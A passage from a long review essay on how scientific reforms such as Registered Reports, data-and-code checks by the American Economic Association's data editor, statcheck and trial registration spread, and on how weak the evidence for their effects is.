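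### Accepting the study before the results

A preregistered study that finds nothing is still hard to publish, so its author still has a reason to look for a more publishable result. Registered Reports remove much of that reason. Pick, Takola and colleagues describe the process in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. Authors submit their introduction and methods before collecting data, and reviewers can ask for changes to the design. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. After the study, reviewers check the finished paper against it.

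Under this format, a significant result helps authors get the paper published no more than a null one would, and an undeclared change to the analysis puts an accepted paper at risk. The format also requires someone to read the plan, which may never happen with an ordinary preregistration.

Pick and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, in which 44% of Registered Reports in psychology supported their hypothesis, compared with 96% of standard articles. The 96% can't be an honest record of what psychologists find. Suppose 70% of their hypotheses are true, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect. Then about 57.5% of studies (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05) should support their hypothesis. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% would.

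Some of the gap may come from which studies researchers choose to submit as Registered Reports. The format suits researchers who doubt an earlier finding and want to publish a replication even if it fails, and such studies should produce more null results. This probably doesn't explain the whole 52-point gap, but because the studies weren't randomly assigned to the format, the comparison can't show how much it does explain. Pick and colleagues also cite research in which other scientists rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than standard articles, which makes it less likely that the null results just reflect poor studies.

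Registered Reports remain a small part of the literature. Authors have to wait for a review before they can start a study, which is awkward for a doctoral student or a team with a fixed grant. Economists have mostly tried the idea on a small scale. Experimental Economics (2019) invited submissions for a symposium of five to seven papers, though most of the economists in Imai and colleagues' survey viewed the format favourably.

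### Objections

Some psychologists think preregistration treats the wrong problem. Imai and colleagues list several critics, including Szollosi and colleagues (2020), who would rather see better theories. Suppose a theory predicts that distraction harms memory but doesn't specify which memory test should show the effect. A researcher who names one test in advance has still chosen it arbitrarily. If the theory had specified the test, the researcher would have had much less room for p-hacking.

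This is right about theories, but the timing still matters. Picking the best of several outcomes afterwards raises the chance of a false alarm, while an arbitrary choice made beforehand doesn't, and readers can't tell from the paper alone which happened. Preregistration helps them judge how hard a test a hypothesis has passed, though not whether it was worth testing.

Economists worry more that pre-analysis plans are rigid and take a lot of work. A field trial can last for years, and in that time participants may drop out, a government may cancel the programme, or someone may invent a better statistical method. Planning for every possibility quickly becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no decisions already give 1,024 possible analyses. The work is also harder for junior researchers, who have fewer assistants. *In Praise of Moderation*, by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, argues that filling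 in the registry's own fields usually brings the main benefits of a plan, and that only some cases call for more detail.

The usual reply is that a plan should record what researchers intended without binding them to it. Most of the economists whom Imai and colleagues surveyed would allow unlimited departures from a plan if researchers document and justify them. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) provides ways to correct the statistics for such departures. When the paper applied them to a study of sleep among the urban poor, the correction ranged from nothing to enough to matter economically, depending on why the researchers had departed from their plan.

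That addresses the worry about rigidity better than the one about cost. Brodeur and colleagues found signs of less p-hacking only in studies with a separate plan, which seems to count against Banerjee and colleagues' lighter approach. But researchers could in principle give the same detail in the registry's fields, and the evidence that plans help is too weak to show how long they should be.

A more practical objection is that readers trust results labeled "preregistered" more than they should. Economists in the survey gave more credence to significant results from preregistered tests, but Brodeur and colleagues found no clear benefit from registration alone. Readers have to check the plan to find out whether it was vague or not followed. About 70% of the surveyed economists said they check it at least sometimes when they review a paper, but they disagreed about whose job it is.

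Simonsohn, who strongly favours preregistration, found that about half of the papers that used AsPredicted linked to an anonymous version of the plan meant only for reviewers. In a handful of papers that used OSF, he could not find the plan at all. He wants journals to spend about ten minutes per paper checking that the link works, and to require researchers to preregister experiments or justify not doing so. Readers could then compare the plan with the paper, but someone would still have to make that comparison.

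## What changed when journals checked the results and software did part of the work?

The American Economic Association lets economists register a field experiment after it has ended, but it is much stricter about data and code. Since 2019 it has paid students to run authors' code before its journals publish a paper. For about 15 years before that, authors only had to submit their files, and many of those files did not reproduce the published results. Some psychology journals use a free program called statcheck for a narrower check, and errors in their articles have fallen faster than in similar journals.

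### Files that nobody ran

Reproducing a paper means repeating its analysis on the same data to see whether the same numbers come out. Replicating it usually means collecting new data, which is a harder test. In 1986 a team of economists reproduced only 13% of the results they tried from the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, which then had no rule on sharing data. In 2003 two other economists failed to reproduce several articles from the *American Economic Review*. Ben Bernanke, then the *Review*'s editor, responded in 2004 by requiring authors to submit their data and code (Chang and Li, 2018).

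Other journals adopted similar rules. By 2017 just over half of 343 economics journals had one, though some posted files only sporadically. Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reproducibility of Economics Research*, tested what such a rule achieves when nobody systematically checks the code. They chose the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, which had required authors to share data since its first issue in 2009. Undergraduates tried to reproduce each article's tables and figures using only the posted files, without contacting the authors for help.

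The Labor Dynamics Institute's *Post-publication Replication* gives the final figures from this project, which the institute ran at Cornell University. The students assessed 274 articles. The rule had persuaded authors to post some files for all of them, but for 122 the data were confidential, commercial or otherwise missing from the files, so the students did not attempt those. They fully reproduced the results of 68 (45%) of the remaining 152 articles and partly reproduced another 66, often after complicated changes to the code.

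Trained economists with more time might have done better, though Chang and Li also reproduced fewer than half of the papers in their sample, even with the authors' help. Herbert and colleagues found that economists do not cite reproducible papers more often than others, and suggest that authors therefore have little reason to do the extra work.

### Students run the code

The association appointed Lars Vilhuber, an economist at Cornell who had worked on that project, as its first data editor in 2018, and the checks began the following year. *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (Vilhuber, Son and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. It starts once an editor has conditionally accepted a paper, when the authors badly want it published and have nearly finished with it. They submit a "replication package" containing the data, all the code and a README file that explains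 where the data came from and how to run the code.

A student then checks whether the package includes code for every table, figure and number in the paper, runs the code, and compares the output with the manuscript. The student also checks whether an outsider could tell where the data came from and how to get them. The lab sends the authors a report on what to fix, and the authors send back a corrected package. The association can withhold final acceptance until they do.

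The students need some experience with statistical software but don't have to be good programmers. Their training takes about 20 hours and includes three practice cases:

- A made-up article with one table, whose code stops with an error because it needs an add-on that the README does not mention.
- A real article whose authors left out the code for some figures, which Vilhuber and colleagues say is surprisingly common.
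- A real article that uses confidential Scandinavian records, so the students can't run the code and judge only the description of the data.

Confidential data are the hardest problem for any sharing rule, since they had prevented checks of so many of the earlier articles. Under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, authors who can't publish their data must still publish their code, say where the data came from, and keep the data and code for at least five years. They generally can't promise data "upon request" if they would approve the requests themselves. Some authors give the data editor a private copy. The association can also ask an outside researcher who already has access to the data to run the code, and its *Protocol for Third-party Verifications* includes a template email for this.

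The lab has handled about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, according to the American Economic Association's data editor. Reports outnumber manuscripts by about 1,700, so the lab often had to look at a package again after the authors revised it. It now handles about 400 articles a year, and 201 undergraduates have taken part.

The checks are fairly cheap. In 2022 about 15 to 20 students worked in a given week, each for up to 10 hours during term. At 400 articles a year, that comes to roughly 20 to 25 hours of student time per article, or about $300 at the starting wage at the time, not counting supervisors. Cornell provides the computing time and waives tuition for the graduate students who help. Even so, the data editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years, and can't use the current budget to help less prominent journals set up similar checks.

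Vilhuber and colleagues acknowledge that a package can run without errors and still give wrong results. If an author has coded men as women throughout, the student checking the package will get the same wrong answer. They argue that a complete package at least makes such errors easier for other researchers to find. They also say the association is still debating whether checking before publication is the most efficient approach.

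Other leading journals have followed only in part. In 2023, Seibold listed data editors at the *Review of Economic Studies* and *Econometrica*. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Journal of Political Economy* followed the association's policy but had no data editor.

### Grading the rules

The levels in the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines separate these kinds of rule. In the 2015 version's standard for data, level 1 requires authors to state whether their data are available, level 2 requires them to deposit the data, and level 3 also requires someone to reproduce the analysis before publication. The *American Economic Review*'s data policy was at about level 2 for roughly its first 15 years and then moved to level 3. More than 2,000 journals have policies that match at least one of the 2015 standards, but a journal can meet that criterion without requiring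 anyone to share anything.

The 2025 version, by Grant and colleagues, treats rerunning the analysis as a separate item. A journal can therefore certify that authors have deposited a complete, well-labelled data file without implying that anyone has reproduced their results. The students' experience with the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* shows why it is useful to separate these claims.

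### How many papers reproduce?

The largest test so far is part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) covered a random sample of 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 62 journals. The researchers looked for each paper's data online and emailed the author if they found none. They obtained data for 24% of the papers (95% confidence interval 21 to 28) and both data and code for 20%.

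The analysts could then test 145 papers, including some whose datasets they rebuilt from original sources such as public surveys. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if the effect was within 15% of the published figure and any p value was within 0.05 of the published one.

| What the analysts had | Papers (rounded) | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
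| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| Data rebuilt from the original source | 40 | 11% | 38% |

Some of the gap between the rows is probably due to differences between authors, since people who share tidy code may also make fewer mistakes. But much of it must come from the difficulty of the task. Researchers who clean a large survey make dozens of small decisions, such as how to treat a missing income, and rarely describe them all in the paper. An analyst who guesses one of them differently will get slightly different numbers even if the authors made no mistake. So the 11% is not the share of these papers with correct results, and readers often can't tell from a failed reproduction whether the authors or the analysts went wrong.

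The study's results also depend on which papers the analysts could test. Of the papers tested, 72% reproduced at least approximately, but the share falls to about 17.5% of the whole sample if every paper without data counts as a failure. The lower figure is the share that an outsider could verify with reasonable effort. The higher one is probably closer to the share of papers that report their results accurately, though authors who withhold their data might also be more careless.

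### Sharing rules or different fields?

In this study, papers in journals with sharing rules more often had available data and reproducible results. Data were available for 16% of papers in journals that required neither sharing nor checks, 88% in journals that required data, and 66% in journals that required data and code. The journals that required both may look worse because Miske and colleagues counted restricted data as unavailable, and all 11 such cases came from economics. Among the papers they could test, the analysts exactly reproduced 40% from journals with no rules and about 70% from journals that required sharing.

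The rules may not explain all of this, because they were concentrated in certain fields. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals in the sample had a rule on sharing or checking, compared with 7% of the others. Comparing journals with and without rules therefore largely means comparing economists and political scientists with psychologists, sociologists and education researchers. These groups differ in their training, the kinds of data they use and what colleagues expect of them. Miske and colleagues looked at the journals' policies only as a follow-up, and they call the evidence that policies improve reproducibility suggestive.

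Data availability also varies widely within the broad fields. Data were available for 51% of papers in economics but only 10% in finance, although researchers in both use similar statistical methods. Methods alone therefore can't explain the pattern. Commercial data might explain part of it, because companies often forbid researchers to share it.

A comparison within one field is more convincing. *Journal Data Sharing Policies and Statistical Reporting Inconsistencies in Psychology* (Nuijten, Borghuis and colleagues, 2017) compared two decision-making journals that shared 17 editorial board members. In 2011 *Judgment and Decision Making* began encouraging authors to submit their raw data for review, and it then posted the data of accepted papers. Among its articles with standard test results, the share with open data rose from 11 of 128 to 118 of 135. At the *Journal of Behavioral Decision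 Making*, which had no such policy, the share went from none of 117 to 2 of 118.

The two journals are so similar that a change this large in one of them is hard to attribute to anything but the policy. The change also shows that psychologists will share data if an editor asks at the right moment. Authors who have just submitted a paper have an obvious reason to agree, even if the editor only encourages sharing. But Nuijten and colleagues did not assess whether the posted files were complete or usable, and economists had found that many posted files were not.

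SCORE provides very little evidence on whether checking papers before publication helps, because only two of its 62 journals (3%) did this in 2018. The analysts exactly reproduced 65% of the papers they tested from journals that checked, no better than for journals that only required sharing. But a result from two journals could easily be misleading. The *American Economic Review* started its checks only after the last of these papers had appeared. By mid-2025, 19% of the journals were checking, so we could learn more by repeating the study on newer papers.

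### More recent papers in economics and political science

In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. Saunders notes in *Half the Building Is Still Standing* that these papers date from 2022–23, after many journals had tightened their rules, while the SCORE papers date from 2009 to 2018.

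The 85% isn't directly comparable with the 45% of articles that the Cornell students had fully reproduced, because Brodeur and colleagues counted claims, while the students needed to match an article's tables and figures. If each article made five claims, and each claim had an 85% chance of reproducing independently of the others, all five would reproduce in only 0.85⁵, or about 44%, of articles. Real claims in the same article tend to succeed or fail together, so the share would be higher, but part of the apparent improvement from 45% to 85% comes from the way the researchers counted. We also can't tell from the 85% how much the journals' sharing rules contributed, because there was no comparison group of journals without such a rule.

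Brodeur and colleagues then tested whether the results held up under reasonable changes to the analysis. When they reanalysed the data, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. The median reanalysed estimate was 99% of its published size. These findings are compatible because a small change can make a borderline estimate lose significance. For example, an estimate 2.1 times its standard error is significant at the 5% level. If another method leaves the estimate unchanged but raises its standard error by 8%, the ratio drops to 1.94 and the result is no longer significant.

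Some of the lost 28% must therefore be borderline results that authors had reported too confidently. Others may have depended on an unusual choice of method. Research teams with more experience found the published results less robust, so a different group of analysts might have reached a different figure. A data editor's students would not have caught either kind of result, since they run only the authors' chosen analysis. Readers who want to know how a result would look under another method still have to try it themselves, and they need the data and code.

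### A program that recalculates p values

Running someone's code takes hours, but software can find some mistakes in seconds without any data. This works in psychology because researchers report their tests in a standard format, such as t(48) = 1.43, p = .158. In a simple comparison, 1.43 is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and 48 is the "degrees of freedom", which depends on the number of participants. These two numbers determine the p value, so anyone can recalculate it and check it against the printed one.

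Statcheck does this for a whole article. It converts the article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format, recalculates each p value and lists any that do not match. In this example it gets .159 where the author wrote .158. Statcheck accepts the result because the author may have rounded the 1.43 from anything between 1.425 and 1.435, which would give p values from .158 to .161. If the author had written p = .04, statcheck would have flagged a serious error, because the reported result would be significant and the recalculated one would not.

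Such mistakes are common. Nuijten and colleagues cite several large surveys in which roughly half of the psychology articles with significance tests had at least one p value that did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. In about one in eight articles, a mismatch changed whether a result was significant. Many are probably typing or copying errors, but a referee is unlikely to recalculate a dozen p values by hand.

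Michèle Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts tested whether journals could prevent these errors in *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* (2024). They compared two journals that had started using statcheck during peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two similar journals that had not. The study covered more than 7,000 articles and 147,000 test results from before and after the change. The rate of mismatched p values, including those that changed whether a result was significant, fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck.

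The journals chose to adopt statcheck, so their editors may already have cared more about accuracy, and *Psychological Science* had made several other reforms in the preceding years. Nuijten also helped to write the program. But she and Wicherts preregistered the comparison, and it is easy to see how the tool would reduce errors, since an author who is told that a particular number is wrong can correct it in a minute. None of the other reforms at *Psychological Science* pointed authors to individual errors.

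Data sharing doesn't seem to have the same effect. Nuijten and colleagues had expected authors to double-check their numbers if others would see the data. But at *Judgment and Decision Making*, the average share of mismatched results per article rose from 9.7% to 11.0% after the new policy, while at the other journal it fell from 9.1% to 7.0%. The difference between these changes could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval (an odds ratio of about 0.75 to 2.8) suggests the policy is unlikely to have cut the odds of an error by more than about a quarter. They also compared psychology articles from two publishers with different data policies, and articles with and without badges in *Psychological Science*. Overall, they found no relationship between data sharing and errors of this kind.

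This makes sense, because a reader can see without the data that t(48) = 1.43 and p = .04 are inconsistent. The information was already in the paper, but no one was responsible for checking it. Data sharing lets people find deeper errors, such as a miscoded variable, but we can't tell from a comparison of p values whether sharing reduces those errors.

Statcheck handles only a few common kinds of test, and only when the author reports every part of the result in the expected format. In the two decision-making journals, it found usable results in 65% of the articles. It would find little to check in an economics paper, where the results are mostly tables of estimates and standard errors. It also can't identify which of the printed numbers is wrong, so a careless author could correct the p value when the mistake was in the test statistic. Still, these limits are reasonable for a check that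 takes almost no effort. The publisher PsychOpen also uses it on its articles.

### Software that reads the whole paper

Economists are now trying software that can look for a wider range of mistakes. In August 2026 the American Economic Association announced that its journals would use an AI tool called Refine on papers that have received, or are likely to receive, an invitation to revise. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, says Refine will serve only as a technical check and won't judge a paper's importance. The Econometric Society also uses Refine, according to a statement by Refine in Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026).

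Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports a claim by Ben Golub, one of Refine's creators, that the tool found problems in at least a third of papers already refereed at top journals. That figure is impressive if the problems were real and mattered, but judging it also requires knowing how many of the tool's complaints were wrong. When junior reviewers checked trial reports with COBPeer, about four in ten of their complaints were unjustified.

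The association has allowed for such errors by encouraging authors to address only the suggestions they find useful. This makes Refine much weaker than the data editor, who can hold up a paper. Leaving the decision to authors is probably the right way to start with a tool that can be mistaken about economics, but they may ignore the complaints that would take the most work to fix.

AI could also take over some of the students' work. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) proposes a system in which a language model leads the attempt to reproduce a paper and flags possible problems. One reason it gives is that AI may reduce the work of writing papers faster than it reduces the work of checking them. At about 20 hours of student time per article, a journal that received many more acceptable papers would soon need either more students or such a system.

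### The Open Science Framework runs short of money

Rules about sharing are easier to follow if researchers have somewhere to put their files. In psychology this was often the Open Science Framework (OSF), which opened in 2012. A team could keep its working files there during a study, make them public at the end under a permanent link, and connect them to its preregistration and its paper. In *OSF Will Stop Accepting Your Research Files, You Can Use ResearchBox Instead*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) write that the OSF became the leading platform of its kind almost overnight, and that it made open science easier to endorse by making it easier to practise.

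In 2026 the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that runs OSF, announced that it could not afford to continue OSF in its current form. According to its *OSF is Changing*, users cannot create new projects from 16 November 2026, and all existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027. Public projects will stay online with the same links, but the center expects to remove private ones eventually and intends to give a year's notice. Researchers can still post preregistrations and preprints (papers not yet published in a journal) and link them to files stored elsewhere.

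The center says that keeping OSF as it was would cost $4 million to $5 million a year, which it does not expect to raise. The openness that let any psychologist start a project in minutes also allowed misuse, which added to the cost. Simonsohn and colleagues quote the center's director, Brian Nosek, on spammers who set up thousands of accounts to share pirated films and advertise health supplements. Many researchers also used OSF as free private storage and never made their files public.

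The center recommends other places for researchers to put their data, such as Zenodo, a free repository hosted by the physics laboratory CERN. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend their own service, ResearchBox, which nearly 9,000 researchers were using in August 2026. They designed it to avoid OSF's problems, for example by requiring a non-anonymous email address to open an account and limiting how long files can stay private without renewal.

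The change should therefore do less damage than it might have ten years ago, when there were fewer alternatives. It mostly adds work for researchers in the middle of a study. A psychologist who preregistered on OSF in 2025 and finishes collecting data after February 2027 will have to post the data elsewhere and add a link to the registration. The center has also had to write guidance for journals and funders whose rules refer to OSF projects.

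## How good is the evidence that these measures caused the change?

The evidence is weak for most of these reforms. Editors usually adopted a reform because they believed in it, and researchers later checked whether articles had improved. Such studies can show that fuller reporting or data sharing became more common, but often not why. Trial registration probably has the strongest evidence that doesn't come from an experiment, because so many researchers registered their trials just before the editors' deadline.

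### A search for tests

Dudda and colleagues tried to find every study that had tested a way of making research more reproducible. On 18 August 2023 they searched databases including Medline and PsycINFO, then screened the 36,063 records they found. They kept 86 articles, which reported 105 studies. Only 15 of those studies directly measured whether results could be reproduced or replicated.

Only six of the 105 studies were randomised experiments, and none of those six was among the 15, so none of the 105 had randomly assigned a reform and then checked whether it made results more reproducible. Another 27 studies compared groups with and without a reform at a single point in time, and 21 compared articles from before a reform with different articles from after it. Another 25 measured outcomes only after a reform.

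Both studies of badges among the 15 were of this last kind. *Incentivising research data sharing* describes a similar check of 25 articles with open data badges in *Psychological Science*. Researchers reproduced the numbers in nine articles on their own and in six more with the authors' help. Without a matching set of articles from before badges, we can't tell whether badges made any difference.

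Dudda and colleagues call the evidence "remarkably limited". They found no studies of 52 of the 69 kinds of measure they had listed in advance. Researchers reached a positive conclusion about the measure they tested in 60 of the 105 studies, and found harm in only one. Dudda and colleagues suspect that some researchers publish selectively or interpret their results too favourably, and they want people with less at stake to run the tests. They add that a checklist or a data policy is unlikely to make reporting worse, which could also explain why so few studies found harm.

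One person screened most of the titles for the review, and the team did not formally grade the quality of the studies. The search also came before the comparison of journals using statcheck and the trial of article templates. But in a newer map of the evidence, cited in *Prioritising measures and interventions to strengthen research reproducibility* (2026), most evaluations still concern reporting quality and data availability. Trial registration, which spread faster than the other reforms, has had few formal evaluations.

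Dudda and colleagues acknowledge that some practices may be worth adopting without a trial, such as sharing code, since nobody can rerun code that the author has kept private. But they argue that reforms take up the time of authors and editors, who should know how much they get in return. This argument seems right for checklists and badges, where the benefit is in doubt, but is less persuasive for data sharing, where the open question is mostly how to get people to do it.

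### Before and after

The simplest design compares articles from before and after a reform. Its main weakness is that reporting may have been improving anyway. The best-known example is the steep rise in data sharing at *Psychological Science* after it introduced badges. A gradual trend is unlikely to explain that rise, but *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* repeats Hilda Bastian's criticism that the journal had introduced four other measures in the same year.

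A change in the mix of journals can also distort a before-and-after comparison. *Did the reporting of prognostic studies of tumour markers improve* examined REMARK, a checklist for studies of whether a tumour marker predicts how patients will fare. Among papers that did not cite the checklist, the average completeness score seemed to rise from 53.4% before it appeared to 57.7% afterwards. When the researchers kept only the four journals sampled in both periods, the scores were 56.5% and 56.4%, so the apparent rise came from the change in journals.

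Even within one journal, the reporting in published papers can improve because editors become more selective, without authors reporting any better. In the *BMJ Open* trial of an expert check, Blanco and colleagues scored all 24 manuscripts before peer review. The manuscripts adequately reported an average of about 4.6 of eight items. The 18 that survived the first round had averaged 5.2, and the six that the journal rejected had averaged 2.7. Rejection therefore raised the average by about 0.6 items before any authors revised their manuscripts.

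Blanco and colleagues counted the rejection of a poor report as a success, and gave each rejected manuscript a final score of eight minus its starting score. This is reasonable for someone who reads only that journal, but too generous for the literature as a whole, because authors can publish the same incomplete paper elsewhere.

A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when it finds no improvement, because these biases mostly inflate the figures. The American Physiological Society revised its instructions to authors in 2016 and 2018, after an audit criticised reporting in the *Journal of Neurophysiology*. *Poor statistical reporting, inadequate data presentation and spin persist despite Journal awareness* examined 580 of the journal's papers from 2019 and 2020. Several practices were unchanged or worse, and 60% of papers still wrongly gave the standard error of the mean, which readers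 often mistake for the spread of the data.

### Comparison journals

A second design adds similar journals that did not adopt the reform, which removes any trend that both groups shared. If the share of articles reporting blinding rose from 30% to 50% in the reforming journals and from 30% to 40% in the others, the estimated effect is 10 percentage points instead of 20.

Some apparent successes look weaker when other journals are considered. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* compared journals that did and did not support the checklist for animal research, and found small improvements in both. By 2015 the two groups did not differ significantly in which items they fully reported. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* found that more articles stated the sex of the animals after *Nature* introduced a checklist. But that total included articles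 from a rival journal, *Cell*, and the increase was not clear in *Nature* alone.

Before-and-after studies with comparison journals can also support a reform. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) examined a checklist that the *Nature* journals made compulsory during revision. It compared 223 articles from before the change with 225 from after it, and with similar articles in other journals. Hair and colleagues cite it as showing a significant improvement over the comparison journals, which is more than their own trial found at *PLOS ONE*. Perhaps a compulsory checklist works better than an emailed request that authors could ignore. But the *Nature* journals may have had keener staff, or authors who would do more to get published there.

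Comparison journals don't solve the problem of authors choosing journals whose policies suit them, and can make it worse. Suppose two journals each publish 100 articles, and 20 in each share their data. The first journal introduces badges. Fifteen authors who would have shared anyway then submit to it instead of the second, and 15 who don't share switch from the first journal to the second. The first journal rises to 35% and the second falls to 5%, a gap of 30 points, but the total sharing data is still 40 of 200 articles. In practice the new authors would come from dozens of journals, so none would show a noticeable fall.

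The 2005 surge in trial registrations can't have come from authors moving between journals, because the registry counted trials from everywhere, whichever journal later published them.

### Random assignment

Random assignment guards against bias from trends and from authors' choices, because chance alone decides which manuscripts get the treatment. But papers can still drop out later, and if a reform led editors to reject more of the poor manuscripts, the published ones would look better even if the reform had improved none of them. In the trial in which peer reviewers were reminded about CONSORT items, Speich and colleagues could analyse 47.7% of the papers in the reminder group and 47.6% of the others, so dropout probably didn't bias the result.

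Small trials can miss a real effect, as the badge trial at *BMJ Open* may have done. That trial also tested only what a badge adds to an existing policy. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* notes that the journal already required a data sharing statement in every research article and had been the first medical journal to link its articles to datasets in an open repository.

A more basic objection is that the trial should not have randomised individual authors. The Center for Open Science expects badges to work partly by showing readers that their colleagues share data and that the journal approves. Authors in the group without badges can also see other people's badges, so comparing individual authors would miss this influence. The objection is fair, but such an influence should build up over the years, and there is little sign that it has. The report on the *BMJ Open*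 trial cites research in which data sharing at *Psychological Science* had stopped rising by 2016, and badges at *Biostatistics* were associated with an increase in data sharing of only 7.6%.

Trials of single manuscripts also can't test a rule whose strength comes from many journals adopting it at once. Nobody could have randomised the medical editors' deadline manuscript by manuscript. But a publisher with 40 journals could randomly choose 20 to introduce a new rule this year and have the other 20 wait until next year. Dudda and colleagues point out that journals could in principle adopt policies at random, and want editors to be more willing to experiment on their own procedures.

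### The reforms side by side

The numbers in the last column of the table stand for the four stages described at the start: a rule exists (1), authors include the item (2), the item is adequate (3), and published conclusions become more reliable (4). Placing a reform at a stage takes some judgement.

| Reform | Who required it | What authors could lose | Who checked | Cost to the author | Stage |
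|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, medicine | Leading journals | Usually nothing | Statistical referees at some journals | A calculation | 2 |
| Confidence intervals, psychology | A few editors, later the association's manual | Usually nothing | Rarely anyone | Unfamiliar methods for some designs | 1; 2 in some journals |
| CONSORT | Over 600 journals, mostly by endorsement | Usually nothing | Rarely anyone | A long form | 2; 3 for some items |
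| Trial registration | Leading medical journals together | Publication there | Editors, mainly for a number | A free online form | 2; partly 3 |
| Posting trial results | US law | Fines, never imposed | The FDA, rarely | A summary, perhaps of bad news | 2 for most trials |
| Preregistration, psychology | Few journals | Usually nothing | Rarely anyone | A detailed plan | 2 among some experimenters |
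| Registered Reports | Nobody; authors choose the format | An accepted paper | Reviewers, twice | A wait before starting | 3, perhaps 4, for few papers |
| Data and code, American Economic Association | The association's journals | Final acceptance | Paid students | Files that run | 3 |

The last two reforms made the most progress, and they are the only ones in which someone checks the substance and can hold back a paper. This is consistent with the randomised trials of checklists, in which an expert's specific requests achieved more than a form. But with only eight cases, we can't separate the effect of checking from other differences between the reforms. Researchers volunteer for Registered Reports, and economists already worked with code that a stranger could run. Both reforms also apply to a small number of papers, which makes the checking feasible.

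### Why did some reforms spread and others not?

The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) argue in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, that three kinds of pressure make organisations in the same field more alike. Coercive pressure comes from someone who can punish them, such as a government or a funder. Mimetic pressure leads them to copy successful peers when they are unsure what to do. Normative pressure comes from professionals whose shared training gives them the same idea of proper practice.

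*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) gives the example of a public television station in New York that depended on government money and didn't want to upset its critics in Washington. The station also hired consultants, who recommended a more top-down structure to make it seem modern. It came to look like any other broadcaster.

If compulsion spreads a reform, adoption should jump at the deadline among people with something to lose. Trial registration fits this pattern very well. The law on posting trial results and the requirements at the *Journal of Neurophysiology* fit it badly, unless compulsion is taken to include only penalties that people expect to suffer. Putting the word "required" in a journal's instructions is evidently not enough to spread a reform.

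If journals imitate prestigious ones, rules should spread faster than good practice. This is roughly what happened with CONSORT, which hundreds of journals endorsed while their papers improved only a little. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review research that found a similar pattern in American schools, whose structures had grown more alike at the higher levels of administration than at those closer to teaching. Imitation explains less about confidence intervals in psychology, where a leading journal's change in 2014 had little effect on the most comparable journal.

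Shared training, or a new generation replacing an old one, should change a whole field slowly, with or without a rule. Epidemiologists adopted confidence intervals in roughly this way. But trial registrations soared within five months, which is too fast for a new generation to explain, and a generational change should not have reversed when Loftus left *Memory & Cognition*. The slow growth of preregistration fits this explanation, but it would also fit almost any other gradual process. A better test would compare older and younger authors who submitted to the same journal in the same year.

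These mixed results partly reflect problems with the theory. Boxenbaum and Jonsson argue that researchers have measured similarity in so many ways that, after three decades, it is hard to say how well the evidence supports the original claim. They also found little work on how the three pressures interact. This matters here because most of the reforms involved more than one.

Scandals and lawsuits are another popular explanation. *What helps and hinders reproducible research?* describes how well-known failures to reproduce results created an opportunity for reform. Scandals probably do create such opportunities, rather than produce the change themselves. The Paxil lawsuit may have made the medical editors' registration rule easier to defend, but registrations surged a year later, with the deadline. Psychology had a scandal at least as damaging to its reputation, but no shared deadline followed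 and preregistration remained uncommon. Medical journals adopted confidence intervals without any comparable scandal.

People who reuse results can want better reporting for decades without getting it, unless they also control something that authors need. If their pressure were enough, the details they need most should improve. Confidence intervals in medicine fit this, as reviewers need them to combine trials. But Blanco and colleagues chose their eight CONSORT items because reviewers need them to judge the risk of bias, and because trial reports usually cover them poorly. Speich and colleagues add that inadequate reporting keeps some studies out of meta-analyses. By then the author has already published the paper and may never notice the exclusion.

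Nosek's (2018) sequence of steps for reformers is more a plan than an explanation, but it makes predictions. In this sequence, infrastructure makes a practice possible, a better user interface makes it easy, communities make it normal, incentives make it rewarding, and policy makes it required. The Center for Open Science adds that success at the later steps depends on success at the earlier ones.

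A rule seems to need workable tools, either when it is introduced or soon after, but it doesn't seem to need authors to have adopted the practice already. A free trial registry existed before the editors' deadline, but registration became normal only after they had announced their rule. The BMJ asked for confidence intervals before Gardner and Altman had published their book and program, and many authors complied.

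Psychologists followed the sequence more closely, with free registries, badges and prizes, yet preregistration was still rare about a decade later. This may be because most journals never took the last step, but it still shows that the first four steps can leave most of a field unchanged for a long time.

In a conference abstract, Nosek blames uneven progress partly on a coordination problem, since many independent bodies decide how researchers are rewarded. The medical editors avoided this problem by agreeing on a deadline, and the American Economic Association avoided it by owning several leading journals. No comparably powerful group of psychology editors has set a shared deadline for preregistration, so we don't know whether one would have worked.

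## How well do AI evaluation reports state their uncertainty?

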